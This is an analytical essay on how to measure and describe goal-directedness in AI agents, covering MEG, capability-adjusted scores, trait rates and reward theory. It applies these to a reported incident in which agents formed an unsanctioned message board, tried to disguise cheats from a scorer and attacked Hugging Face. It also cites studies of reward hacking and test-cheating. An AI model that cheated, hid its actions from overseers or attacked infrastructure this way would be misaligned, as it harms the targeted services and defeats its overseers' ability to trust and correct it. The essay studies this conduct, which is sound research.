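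The other difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit many goals. A cat that catches mice also fills its stomach and reduces the number of mice in the house, and its behaviour may be plastic and persistent with respect to all three outcomes. Someone using the intentional stance can try to choose between these goals by working out what the cat believes and wants, but someone using a purely behavioural definition must distinguish them by the cat's behaviour alone.

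### A measure in nats

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea of predictive usefulness into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. An investigator proposes a goal, written as a utility function U that gives each outcome a value. MEG measures how much better one can predict the agent's choices by assuming that it optimises U than by guessing at random.

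To make predictions, the investigator needs a model of how an agent with this goal would behave, and should not assume that it always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average level of utility that the agent could attain. For each level they take the most random policy that attains it, because any less random policy would build in further assumptions about the agent. These policies make up the set Π_U. The goal-directedness of the agent's actual policy π is

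MEG_U(π) = max over π* in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log 1/|dom(D)| ) ].

Here D is a decision, Pa_D is the information it directly depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what happens when the agent follows its actual policy. The first logarithm is high when π* gives a high probability to the choice the agent makes. The formula subtracts the score of a uniform guess, adds up the result over all decisions, and uses whichever π* best predicts the agent's choices.

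Suppose that an agent makes one decision between two options, of which one advances the task (U = 1) and the other does not (U = 0). If it chooses the task-advancing option with probability p, the best predictor in Π_U uses the same probability, and the formula reduces to

MEG = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

An agent that chooses the option 50% of the time scores 0, since the supposed goal predicts its choices no better than a coin toss. At 90% the score is 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37. At 100% it is ln 2, about 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. Scores are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

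The formula is symmetrical, so an agent that chooses the task-advancing option only 10% of the time also scores 0.37, and one that never chooses it scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistently avoiding an outcome does not happen by chance either. They also offer a signed version, which is negative for any policy that does worse than random choice.

The maximum score rises with every extra decision, because a longer run can provide more evidence. An agent that makes a thousand choices can therefore score far higher than one that makes ten, even if both choose equally consistently. Comparisons between long and short runs should use the score per decision, because otherwise persistence will inflate the result.

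The measure does not exclude the marble in the bowl either. If an investigator treats the marble's rolling direction as a choice between two options and the bottom of the bowl as its goal, the marble scores 0.69, as much as a perfectly consistent agent. MacDermott and colleagues want a measure that comes in degrees, and they acknowledge that its value depends heavily on which variables one chooses. At the extreme, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if its "goal" is defined as performing the actions it performs. They therefore think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative.

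### Unwilling or unable

A low MEG score might mean that an agent pursues the goal half-heartedly, or that it tries hard and is not very good at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full use of ability − random performance).

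If random choices build towers that average 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would average 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16 cm, then its goal-directedness (GD) is 0.5, because 16 cm is halfway between the other two. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does the best it can.

It is difficult to find out what the model could do. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three to five blocks, in which a model can measure a block's height as often as it likes, though each measurement contains random error. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In a separate subtask, it only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors in the subtask, added errors of the same sizes to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, and worked out which two blocks would then have looked tallest. They repeated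 this 10,000 times to find how well the model would have done if it had measured as carefully in the tower task as in the subtask.

All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible, sometimes while the software replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it.

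The ranking of the eight models stayed roughly the same from task to task, which suggests that the researchers were measuring a fairly general trait. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer did not matter, but encouragement did not bring it up to its full ability. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The method also assumes that models use their full ability in the short subtasks. A model that also underperforms on those will look more goal-directed than it is.

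Everitt and colleagues also measured persistence directly by asking models to build a tower of 15 blocks that always collapsed at a certain height, and recording whether the models started again. Psychologists use similar tests on people, including anagrams with no solution. Apart from the Gemini models, the models that rebuilt most also had high GD scores. When the researchers counted repeated measurements instead, weaker models sometimes got stuck producing the same output, so a high count could come from either care or a *Sphex*-like loop.

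This scale does not measure excess, because its maximum is full use of ability. A model that measures a block a thousand times can get the same GD as one that stops after ten if both build the best tower. A model that finds a forbidden shortcut might score above 1 if the researchers had estimated its ability from permitted methods alone. Everitt and colleagues would read that score as a sign that they had misjudged the model's capabilities. However, they note that excessive goal-directedness is a precondition for using unsafe means, and that many ethical principles call for partial goal-directedness, as when someone wants to make money but not by fraud.

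### The empty maze and the choice of cheese

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate their measure with a mouse that moves towards or away from a piece of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, vary the example to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from the maze. All routes are then equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and they conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. Under the formula, however, every policy scores 0, the same as a random one. They acknowledge this in a footnote but argue that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese.

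A tie at zero is acceptable if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because a single empty maze contains no evidence about cheese. But Scheffler's problem of the missing goal remains, because the formula cannot distinguish a mouse that searches every corner from one that wanders about. As with the cat, the best reply is to consider a wider range of mazes. If the mouse goes straight to the cheese in mazes that contain some, its policy has a positive score across the whole collection, and it is reasonable to call its behaviour in the empty maze a search.

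Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the method of Everitt and colleagues might handle such cases, because it accounts for what the agent is able to do. But the method works only when ability affects the outcome. In the empty maze, an agent moving at random finds as much cheese as one using its full ability, so the denominator of GD is zero and the ratio is undefined.

Their objection about granularity is a version of Scheffler's problem of multiple goals. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. One can always add another condition to a goal. A tennis player, for example, might want to win or to win by a certain margin. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how much this affects their measure. In a small grid world, they widened the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy for reaching it. That policy scored 18.9 for the four-square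 goal but 35.4 when an algorithm searched for the utility function that fitted best. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the goal it was optimal for.

An experimenter can separate rival goals by creating situations where they lead to different actions. For example, offering the mouse olives would help show whether it wants cheese in particular or any food. MacDermott and colleagues propose something similar for future work, since a true goal, unlike a spurious one, should still predict behaviour when conditions change. No finite set of tests will settle every possible refinement of a goal, but an investigator of over-pursuit often needs to know only whether an agent seeks to pass within its limits or by any means.

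An agent's goals may be hard to discover if it behaves well whenever doing so serves its purposes. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, success in tests becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, which is one reason to examine their internal activations as well.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the maze. Each mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that sees its rival turn away from the cheese has to decide whether this is a bluff. The causal diagram therefore contains a loop, which the formula does not allow, and the calculations in game-theoretic alternatives grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This objection has no close counterpart in Scheffler. An investigator can avoid the loop by treating the second mouse's policy as fixed,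 but the score then holds only for a mouse with that companion. For agents that exchange messages and adapt to each other, scoring the group may make more sense.

On this account, goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. The score depends on the choice of variables, options and utility function, but investigators who agree on these will calculate the same number from the same policy, whatever their interest in the system. In that respect the measure resembles the intentional stance, whose success or failure Dennett also considered objective.

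### Excess and impossibility in the formula

A high MEG score does not distinguish proper pursuit from over-pursuit. Consider an agent that can finish a task within its limits, finish it by crossing a limit, or stop. If U is 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, the formula treats both ways of finishing as equivalent. U could instead be 1 for finishing within the limits, 0 for stopping and −1 for crossing a limit. The signed scores, in nats, are as follows.

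| What the agent always does | Goal: task finished | Goal: task finished within limits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finishes within its limits | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Finishes by crossing a limit | 0.41 | −1.10 |
| Stops | −1.10 | 0 |

If the utility function includes only the finished task, the careful and reckless agents get the same score, because the calculation leaves out what either gave up or damaged. Adding the limits to the utility function separates their scores, but only in the signed version. Without the sign, both would score 1.10, because the reckless agent avoids the permitted result as consistently as the careful one achieves it.

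The score also does not depend on how serious the violation is. If the penalty for crossing a limit were 1,000 instead of 1, the reckless agent would still score −1.10. Someone has to decide in advance which limits count and then measure the harm separately.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that, under their measure, an agent has no goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect. If every policy leads to the same average utility, the most random policy that attains that utility chooses uniformly among all the options. The two logarithms in the formula are then equal, so their difference is 0. The measure therefore cannot distinguish an agent that spends a week on an unsolvable problem from one that stops at once or types at random, because all three score 0 for goal-directedness towards solving it.

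If the agent could pass by cheating, its score depends on how one describes the goal. It still scores 0 for solving the problem, but it may score highly for passing, because its actions can affect whether it passes. The same behaviour may then support "it was determined to pass" much more strongly than "it was determined to solve the task".

The same reasoning applies to an agent that already has an answer the scorer will accept. Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, and this agent will likewise pass whether it submits now or after further work. The choice to continue therefore has a score of 0 with respect to passing. The agents in July that had the correct answer and kept going were in roughly this position.

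One could recalculate the goal-directedness score in a model where the scorer also checks the method. Continuing might then look highly goal-directed, but only because the investigator has built the agent's mistaken expectation, which is very like a belief, into the model. One could also choose a target that the agent can affect, such as the amount of work it does. An agent that never stops will score highly on that target, but if the investigator chose it only after seeing that the agent never stopped, attributing this goal to the agent is no more informative than saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is.

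### A test with a built-in "too much"

An experimenter needs a task in which more of something eventually becomes worse to observe excess in behaviour. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) built several such tasks in *BioBlue*. In one, a language model had to keep two quantities close to a target of 100 by choosing how much to add to each at every step, while random changes pushed them up or down. The model received a small reward for each unit it added. When a quantity was more than ten units off target, the model also received a penalty of ten for each unit off target. It saw these rewards and penalties separately, so it had the information to notice when it had added too much.

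Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in ten runs of 100 steps each. With a single quantity, both models mostly stayed near the target. With two, they sometimes behaved sensibly for dozens of steps and then drove one quantity upwards without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing the amount it added by five units, until it was adding 325 at a time and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. Each addition of that size earned it a few hundred points but lost it more than 100,000 for the overshoot.

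Another task rewarded a balance between two growing totals, with diminishing returns on each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its ten units fairly evenly at first, then gave all ten to the same total at every step from 11 to 100. Explicitly telling the models to balance the two totals improved their performance but did not prevent the failures.

This is at least a simple form of over-pursuit, since the models continued to increase one quantity despite harm that the task plainly did not allow. It is not reward hacking, because the action with the best rewards was also the one the designers wanted. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these patterns by reading the logs and did not report overall rates, so their examples show that such failures occur but not how often. Both models are also much weaker than current agents.

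The researchers compare the behaviour to that of a runaway optimiser, but they also consider a simpler explanation, that a model increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent actions. The steady increases of five fit that explanation well. The models saw the full history of each run at every step, which they did not need for the task. Rerunning the failed steps with only the current state in view would help separate the two explanations. If a model went back to sensible choices, it had probably been repeating its own earlier actions. If it still added hundreds of units, it would look more like an agent pursuing a maximum.

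## Describing the policy: what the agent does, how often and under which conditions

One can report what Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the balancing task without deciding whether it was pursuing a maximum or repeating itself. If further runs showed how often it gives everything to one total, with and without the history visible, that would be a policy-level description.

Such a description consists of a kind of behaviour B, the conditions c under which the agent runs, and the rate at which B occurs under c. Write hₖ for everything the agent has seen before step k, so that its policy is π(aₖ | hₖ), and μ(oₖ | hₖ, aₖ) for the probability of each output that its surroundings send back. The probability of a whole run is the product over its steps,

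P(τ | c) = ∏ₖ π(aₖ | hₖ) · μ(oₖ | hₖ, aₖ),

and the propensity for B is the total probability of the runs that count as B:

r(B, c) = Σ P(τ | c), summed over every τ in B.

Because μ is part of the formula, a rate can change with the agent's surroundings while the weights stay the same.

This description uses no utility function, whereas calculating MEG requires one. B may include a result, such as a file ending up on a public website, without implying that the agent would look for another way to put it there if the usual way failed. A behavioural definition of a goal does imply this, and a writer's wording can imply it unintentionally. For example, "cheated in order to pass" names a goal, so a policy-level description would instead say "submitted code of a kind that the instructions forbade".

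### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes which tasks agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. If the 93% counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, since (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

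This behaviour should therefore be more common in any evaluation with tasks that agents cannot solve. The obvious intervention is to remove such tasks, or to give agents an accepted way to report that a task looks impossible. But unsolved tasks also keep agents busy for longer, which may itself affect the behaviour. Rerunning some of the same tasks after making them solvable would help show how much of the difference is due to impossibility.

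Participation in the message board also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent. This predicts more trouble from longer runs and suggests limiting their length or requiring the agent to check with someone at some point. It does not show that agents become more reckless as they go on, because even a constant risk per step accumulates. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of turning to the board at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. Dividing the same work among many short runs will hardly reduce the number of incidents if the chance per step is constant, but it will help if the chance rises during a run. A rate per step would distinguish these cases, but OpenAI's graph shows only participation by level of effort.

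A third finding is that agents increasingly probed infrastructure outside their task over part of a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Later versions from similar training can therefore be expected to do so more often than earlier ones, which gives developers reason to repair the training tasks and measure the behaviour during training. OpenAI now plans to set thresholds at which it will intervene during a run. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at roughly the same rate, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply, a change that tracking only the overall rate would have missed.

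After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness (the software that runs the model in a loop and supplies its tools) could reduce that rate more than 100-fold. Preliminary experiments with the setup for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed a similar reduction. The same model should therefore compromise infrastructure much less often in these products than it did in the evaluation, and adding production instructions to research runs would be easy to try. OpenAI changed the prompt and harness together, so the comparison does not show which was responsible.

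A relative reduction also doesn't give the absolute rate. If the original rate were 20%, a 100-fold drop would leave 0.2%, or 100 cases in 50,000 runs. Redwood Research reports that the July experiments were on a similar scale, with tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. The phrase "the agents attacked Hugging Face" leaves out that most agents did neither.

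### Traits as tendencies

People will go on using words like "persistent" and "honest" for agents, and such words can serve as summaries of rates. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, made an early formal proposal of this kind. They define a trait by behavioural tendencies and not by a model's internal states. A trait measure is a function m that takes a set of contexts and the model's responses to them and returns a score:

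m(⟨(c₀, r₀), …, (cₙ, rₙ)⟩) = s.

A model's score s for truthfulness could be the percentage of questions it answers truthfully. The model has the trait consistently if its scores on repeated samples from a stated distribution of inputs stay close to s. One could define persistence as the share of blocked tasks on which an agent continues after ten failures. "This agent is persistent" would then mean that the agent scores high on those tasks, and would not explain why it does.

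Ward and colleagues call a trait stationary if earlier parts of an interaction do not affect it, and reflective if it mirrors them. They filled the start of a conversation with harmful or harmless answers and tested how the model answered next. GPT-4's harmfulness was approximately stationary, while an older model, davinci, tended to continue as the conversation had begun. But GPT-4 became less truthful after a long series of untruthful answers. The tests used multiple-choice questions, so they are only weak evidence about agents with tools.

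The same work defines intention in a way that goes beyond policy-level description, because the definition refers to an outcome. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model tells them to call an ambulance. If the model recommends aspirin instead once it learns that an ambulance is already coming, it counts as having intended the call.

The preceding record can have a very large effect on what coding agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get past the test, and an honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault. Some agents worked in teams and could read a file listing their teammates' earlier submissions.

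| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---:|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, with a sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team, with that sentence and an empty record | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

The weights were fixed throughout, so the differences come from the history hₖ. Vaid varied that history deliberately, which makes these results better evidence about causes than OpenAI's comparison of tasks that already differed. The results also suggest specific interventions. In one experiment with a cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 cheated after two warnings.

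Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy a cheat in the record: an accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply show the agent a method that works. Agents copied the same cheat more often when the record labelled it accepted, which supports the first explanation, but most still copied it when the label was "rejected", which supports the second. The table can be accurate whichever explanation is right. Its rates also depend on the model. When shown an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

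### Reward as a cause and reward as a target

A policy's training history helps explain the behaviour that rates describe. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to set a particular update time on a post on a practice social media site, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent went outside the interface, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI thinks that agents came to improvise message channels by generalising from tasks in which they benefited from working together through an official tool.

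The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, called REINFORCE, shows how reward has this effect. After an attempt that earns reward R, it changes the model's weights θ by

Δθ = α R Σₖ ∇θ log πθ(aₖ | hₖ),

where α sets the size of the change. The gradient, ∇θ, is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the agent's actual actions more probable. A positive reward moves them that way, and a larger one moves them further. Nothing in this formula tells the useful actions in a successful attempt from the forbidden ones, so both become more likely.

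The reward multiplies the update, but the policy need not receive the reward as an input or represent it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued from this that a trained agent will not, in general, aim at reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing a task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, a trainer might press a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. While the robot works, its computations are about trash, and the updates strengthen those computations. If the robot later discovers what the button does, its training has given it no tendency to choose actions in order to get the button pressed.

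Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing reward optimizers, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Some theorems show that certain algorithms must converge on the policy with the most reward, but Turner objects that they require far more exploration than a real agent could survive. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

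On Turner's account, a model that has often earned reward by persisting after errors may have become more likely to persist after errors without wanting the reward, or even a pass. The same training history is also compatible with the model having one of several goals close to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls some of these goals at least as plausible as reward-seeking.

Unlike the robot, language models are trained on text about rewards and scorers before reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in 2022 that this would change which computations training could strengthen, but did not analyse this further. If a model already reasons about what a scorer will reward, and that reasoning leads to high reward, training can reinforce the reasoning along with the actions.

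Højmark and colleagues found evidence of this when they applied their test of opposite beliefs to an early and a late o3 checkpoint. The early checkpoint broke its promise in 40% of runs if it had learned that completion earns reward, and in 24% if it had learned that honesty does. This gap of 16 percentage points grew to 78 by the late checkpoint. The models' sensitivity to the scorer also tended to increase in trivial matters, such as choosing between two equivalent ways of writing a list, while their sensitivity to other authorities changed comparatively little. In one transcript, selected as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data described a scorer that rewards even numbers.

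These results refute any general claim that trained models do not track what a scorer rewards, but they are weaker evidence against Turner's own claim. In the promise experiment, the action that supposedly earned reward also completed the task, so the experiment could not show whether the model would prefer reward to a completed task. The odd-number transcript comes closer to showing this, but it is a single case. The checkpoints had also received no safety training.

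Cheating alone does not show that a model is seeking reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model could have learned a narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how its work is scored. Developers might remove that habit by no longer rewarding skipped tests, but a model that seeks reward could then look for another weakness in the scorer.

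### Means that no table lists

A rate records how often agents did something when they had the opportunity, so it can mislead when an agent reaches the same result another way. In the coding tasks of *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), every agent was instructed not to modify the test file. GPT-5.6 never did, but it cheated in other ways in 86% of its 120 episodes. Counting only edits to the test file would have given a cheating rate of zero. The model's own statements would have been just as misleading, since it had not endorsed a shortcut in any of 200 hypothetical dilemmas.

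The means an agent tends to use can also change while its weights stay the same. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compared agents with and without a stored memory of earlier, harmless sessions. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated by modifying tests at a rate of 0.21 without the memory and 0.68 with it.

Even for a behaviour as broadly defined as cheating, the rate on one task is a poor guide to the rate on another. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of impossible problems in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), but models generally cheated less on the benchmark's other set. In *CheatBench* (2026), agents that rarely cheated in one category of task could cheat often in another, and rewording one sentence of a chess task sharply reduced cheating. Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. On one programming problem, cheating spread to 30% of agents within a few rounds when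 honest agents gave no warnings. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

A model that never cheats in testing may still cheat at a low rate. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in a combined 240 episodes. If we treat the episodes as independent and the two models as alike, this result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 1.2%, which would produce about 250 cases of cheating in 20,000 runs.

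Widening the category to "passes by any forbidden method" would cover unfamiliar means, but it groups very different actions by their outcome. Expecting a new method to belong with the old ones comes close to ascribing a goal. The investigator then needs to know whether the goal improves the predictions enough to justify adding it.

### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way of making this comparison. They describe a system as a "device" by listing how it responds to its inputs, and as an "agent" by stating what it tries to maximise. For any sequence of actions, one can calculate the probability M_d that a collection of mechanical rules gave to it and the probability M_g that a collection of goals gave to it. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

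P(goal-based | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Each side spreads its probability in advance over many rules or many goals, so neither can pick the best-fitting one afterwards and count it as a prediction.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The mechanical rules depended only on the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it. In the goal-based descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and usually took a best step towards it. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so lower is better.

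| What the triangle does | Mechanical | Goal-based |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a goal. The result in the last row depends on letting the goal change along the way. With a fixed goal, the score was 92.14 and the mechanical description did better. The result for the wall-follower is less convincing than it looks, because the only goals allowed were reaching balloons, so "it wants to avoid walls" was never tested.

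A goal-based description can suit a system even if it does no planning. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose strong Go moves without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. The same is true of language models, although it is much less clear which goal to write down.

Consider an invented example. In hundreds of earlier runs, an agent faced with impossible tests has cheated either by editing them or by writing the expected answers into its code. An experimenter blocks both methods and introduces a second agent that is able to mark tests as passed, which no earlier run contained. A goal-based model, on which the agent takes whatever route leads to a pass, gives a probability of 0.30 that it will ask the second agent to do this. A mechanical model built from the table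 of past rates gives 0.01, its allowance for anything not in the table. If the agent asks, then

P(goal-based | it asks) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01) ≈ 0.97.

If the agent does not ask, the probability falls only to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.99), or about 0.41. One surprising act can therefore be much stronger evidence for a goal than one uneventful run is against it.

Each run in which the agent does not ask is evidence for the mechanical model, however, and this evidence accumulates. If the agent asks in just one of ten independent runs, the odds in favour of the goal-based model are only 1.3 to 1, and its probability is 0.57. If it asks in three, the odds are about 2,400 to 1. If it never asks, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the mechanical model. An incident report that describes only the most striking run may lead readers to give the goal-based model a probability of 0.97 when the full set of runs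 may support only 0.57.

The mechanical model in this example is also crude. If the agent's training often rewarded asking other agents for help, a model that included this might give the request a probability of 0.25. Observing the request once would then raise the probability of the goal-based model only from 0.50 to 0.55. The experimenter could separate the two models by letting the agent see that the second agent can no longer mark tests as passed. An agent that was looking for a pass should then stop asking, while one with a habit of asking for help may well continue.

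## One incident described in all three ways

For the July incident, Wijk and colleagues could examine about 1,300 runs instead of a few striking ones. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board that the agents had set up without permission. They recovered more than 70,000 messages and files from this copy.

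Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These analysis agents made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that its harmless-looking label was deceptive. The investigators checked passages by hand but had to trust the AI analysis for much of what they reported.

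OpenAI had shut down the main model after the incident, so the investigators could not run it to see how an agent behaved when its circumstances changed. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so the investigators could not compare these agents with the tens of thousands that had not used it.

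### From an answer to an attack

On 8 July, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another began to exchange messages. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved with the one vulnerability their instructions allowed. Within four hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the evaluation. But their instructions warned that other approaches would fail, and they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. They concluded that a scorer would read each run's transcript to see how the agent had obtained its answer, so they did not simply submit the correct answers.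 They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen an answer obtained by cheating, because they expected the scorer to find that moment and fail the run.

The real scorer made no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think something outside the runs ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, as far as the investigators could tell, no agent had found a general way past the scorer the agents imagined.

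### "Each agent wanted to pass its own task"

This is the simplest motive one could ascribe to the agents. Together with the mistaken belief that the scorer would check the method, it fits the fact that they kept working for days.

Dennett's method requires an interpreter to explain where a false belief came from, and here the instructions and the paper provide that explanation. A false belief added only to save a prediction would explain very little. This one also explains why agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the correct answer to their own task. Someone who wants to pass a test does not normally avoid the answer, but would do so if they believed that seeing it would get them failed.

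Agents were very interested in changing what their transcripts showed of their actions, but not of their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. Explaining this requires a further belief, since the agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would ignore the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, and suggest that the assumption may have come from training or from the paper. This further belief is less convincing than the belief about the check because nobody has identified its source.

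The agents' risky experiments are harder to fit. The group needed agents willing to risk ruining their own tasks to learn more about the scorer or test a possible cheat. Some agents tried to recruit others that had little computing budget left. One volunteer's transcript ends right after its experiment, and the others on the board concluded that it was not coming back.

Poisoned agents often reasoned that they had nothing to lose. One still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance, but it agreed after others urged it to, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." If an agent expects to fail whatever it does, the desire to pass its own task gives it no reason to refuse or to volunteer.

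Let p be the agent's estimate of its chance of passing if it refuses, and q its estimate if it takes the risk. Let B be the number of extra passes that it expects other agents to gain, and w the value it places on another agent's pass compared with its own. It should volunteer if

wB > p − q.

An agent that cares only about its own task has w = 0 and will never accept a loss. Suppose a poisoned agent thinks that volunteering would reduce its chance of passing by 1 percentage point and help 100 others pass. It will volunteer if w is greater than 0.0001, so its sacrifice is evidence of only very slight concern for others. An agent that gave up 50 percentage points for the same benefit would need a w greater than 0.005, which is 50 times that threshold.

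These losses are based on the information the agents had. The actual losses were much larger, because a poisoned agent that had the answer could still have passed by submitting it.

One agent, which called itself 49903, behaved much as the simple motive predicts. It had suggested that agents nearing the end of their runs collect information about the scorer for the others, and several did. When its own turn came, it estimated the risk to its task at more than 10%, decided that the information was not worth that risk, and cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting.

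Other agents did things that make sense only if they had a different desire. They passed on their notes as their runs were ending, and shared discoveries while remarking that this would not help with their own tasks. The clearest cases would be agents that had already solved their tasks and still joined in. Patel and Cotra discuss such agents in the interview *Ajeya Cotra*, although Cotra was unsure of the numbers. No belief about the scorer explains why an agent with a legitimate solution would help others cheat. The agent must have wanted something else, such as the group's success, or have been following the other agents' requests.

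### Helping the group or following orders

*Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the agents learned to make sacrifices through training in groups. Suppose that five agents work on separate tasks and each receives the group's total reward,

R = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅,

where each r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If one agent gives up a 20% chance of being correct and thereby raises the chances of the other four by 10 percentage points each, the expected total rises by 4 × 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.20. Training would then reinforce the sacrifice. An agent could keep this habit in an evaluation that scores each agent separately, where it no longer pays.

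OpenAI has confirmed that it trains models to collaborate through an official tool, but not that it rewards them as a group. The post also cites OpenAI's older system for the video game Dota 2, in which a setting called "team spirit" determined how much each player's reward depended on the team's. OpenAI has therefore used group rewards before, but this doesn't show that it used them for these models.

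A commenter on the post proposes a different explanation. In some training setups, a coordinating agent gives work to subagents, and all of them receive a reward based on the coordinator's result. A subagent could earn that reward by following instructions without understanding how those instructions serve the larger task. If this explains the sacrifices, agents should have made them when a recruiter pressed them to. If the agents had instead learned to value the group's success, their choices should depend on how much they thought the group would gain.

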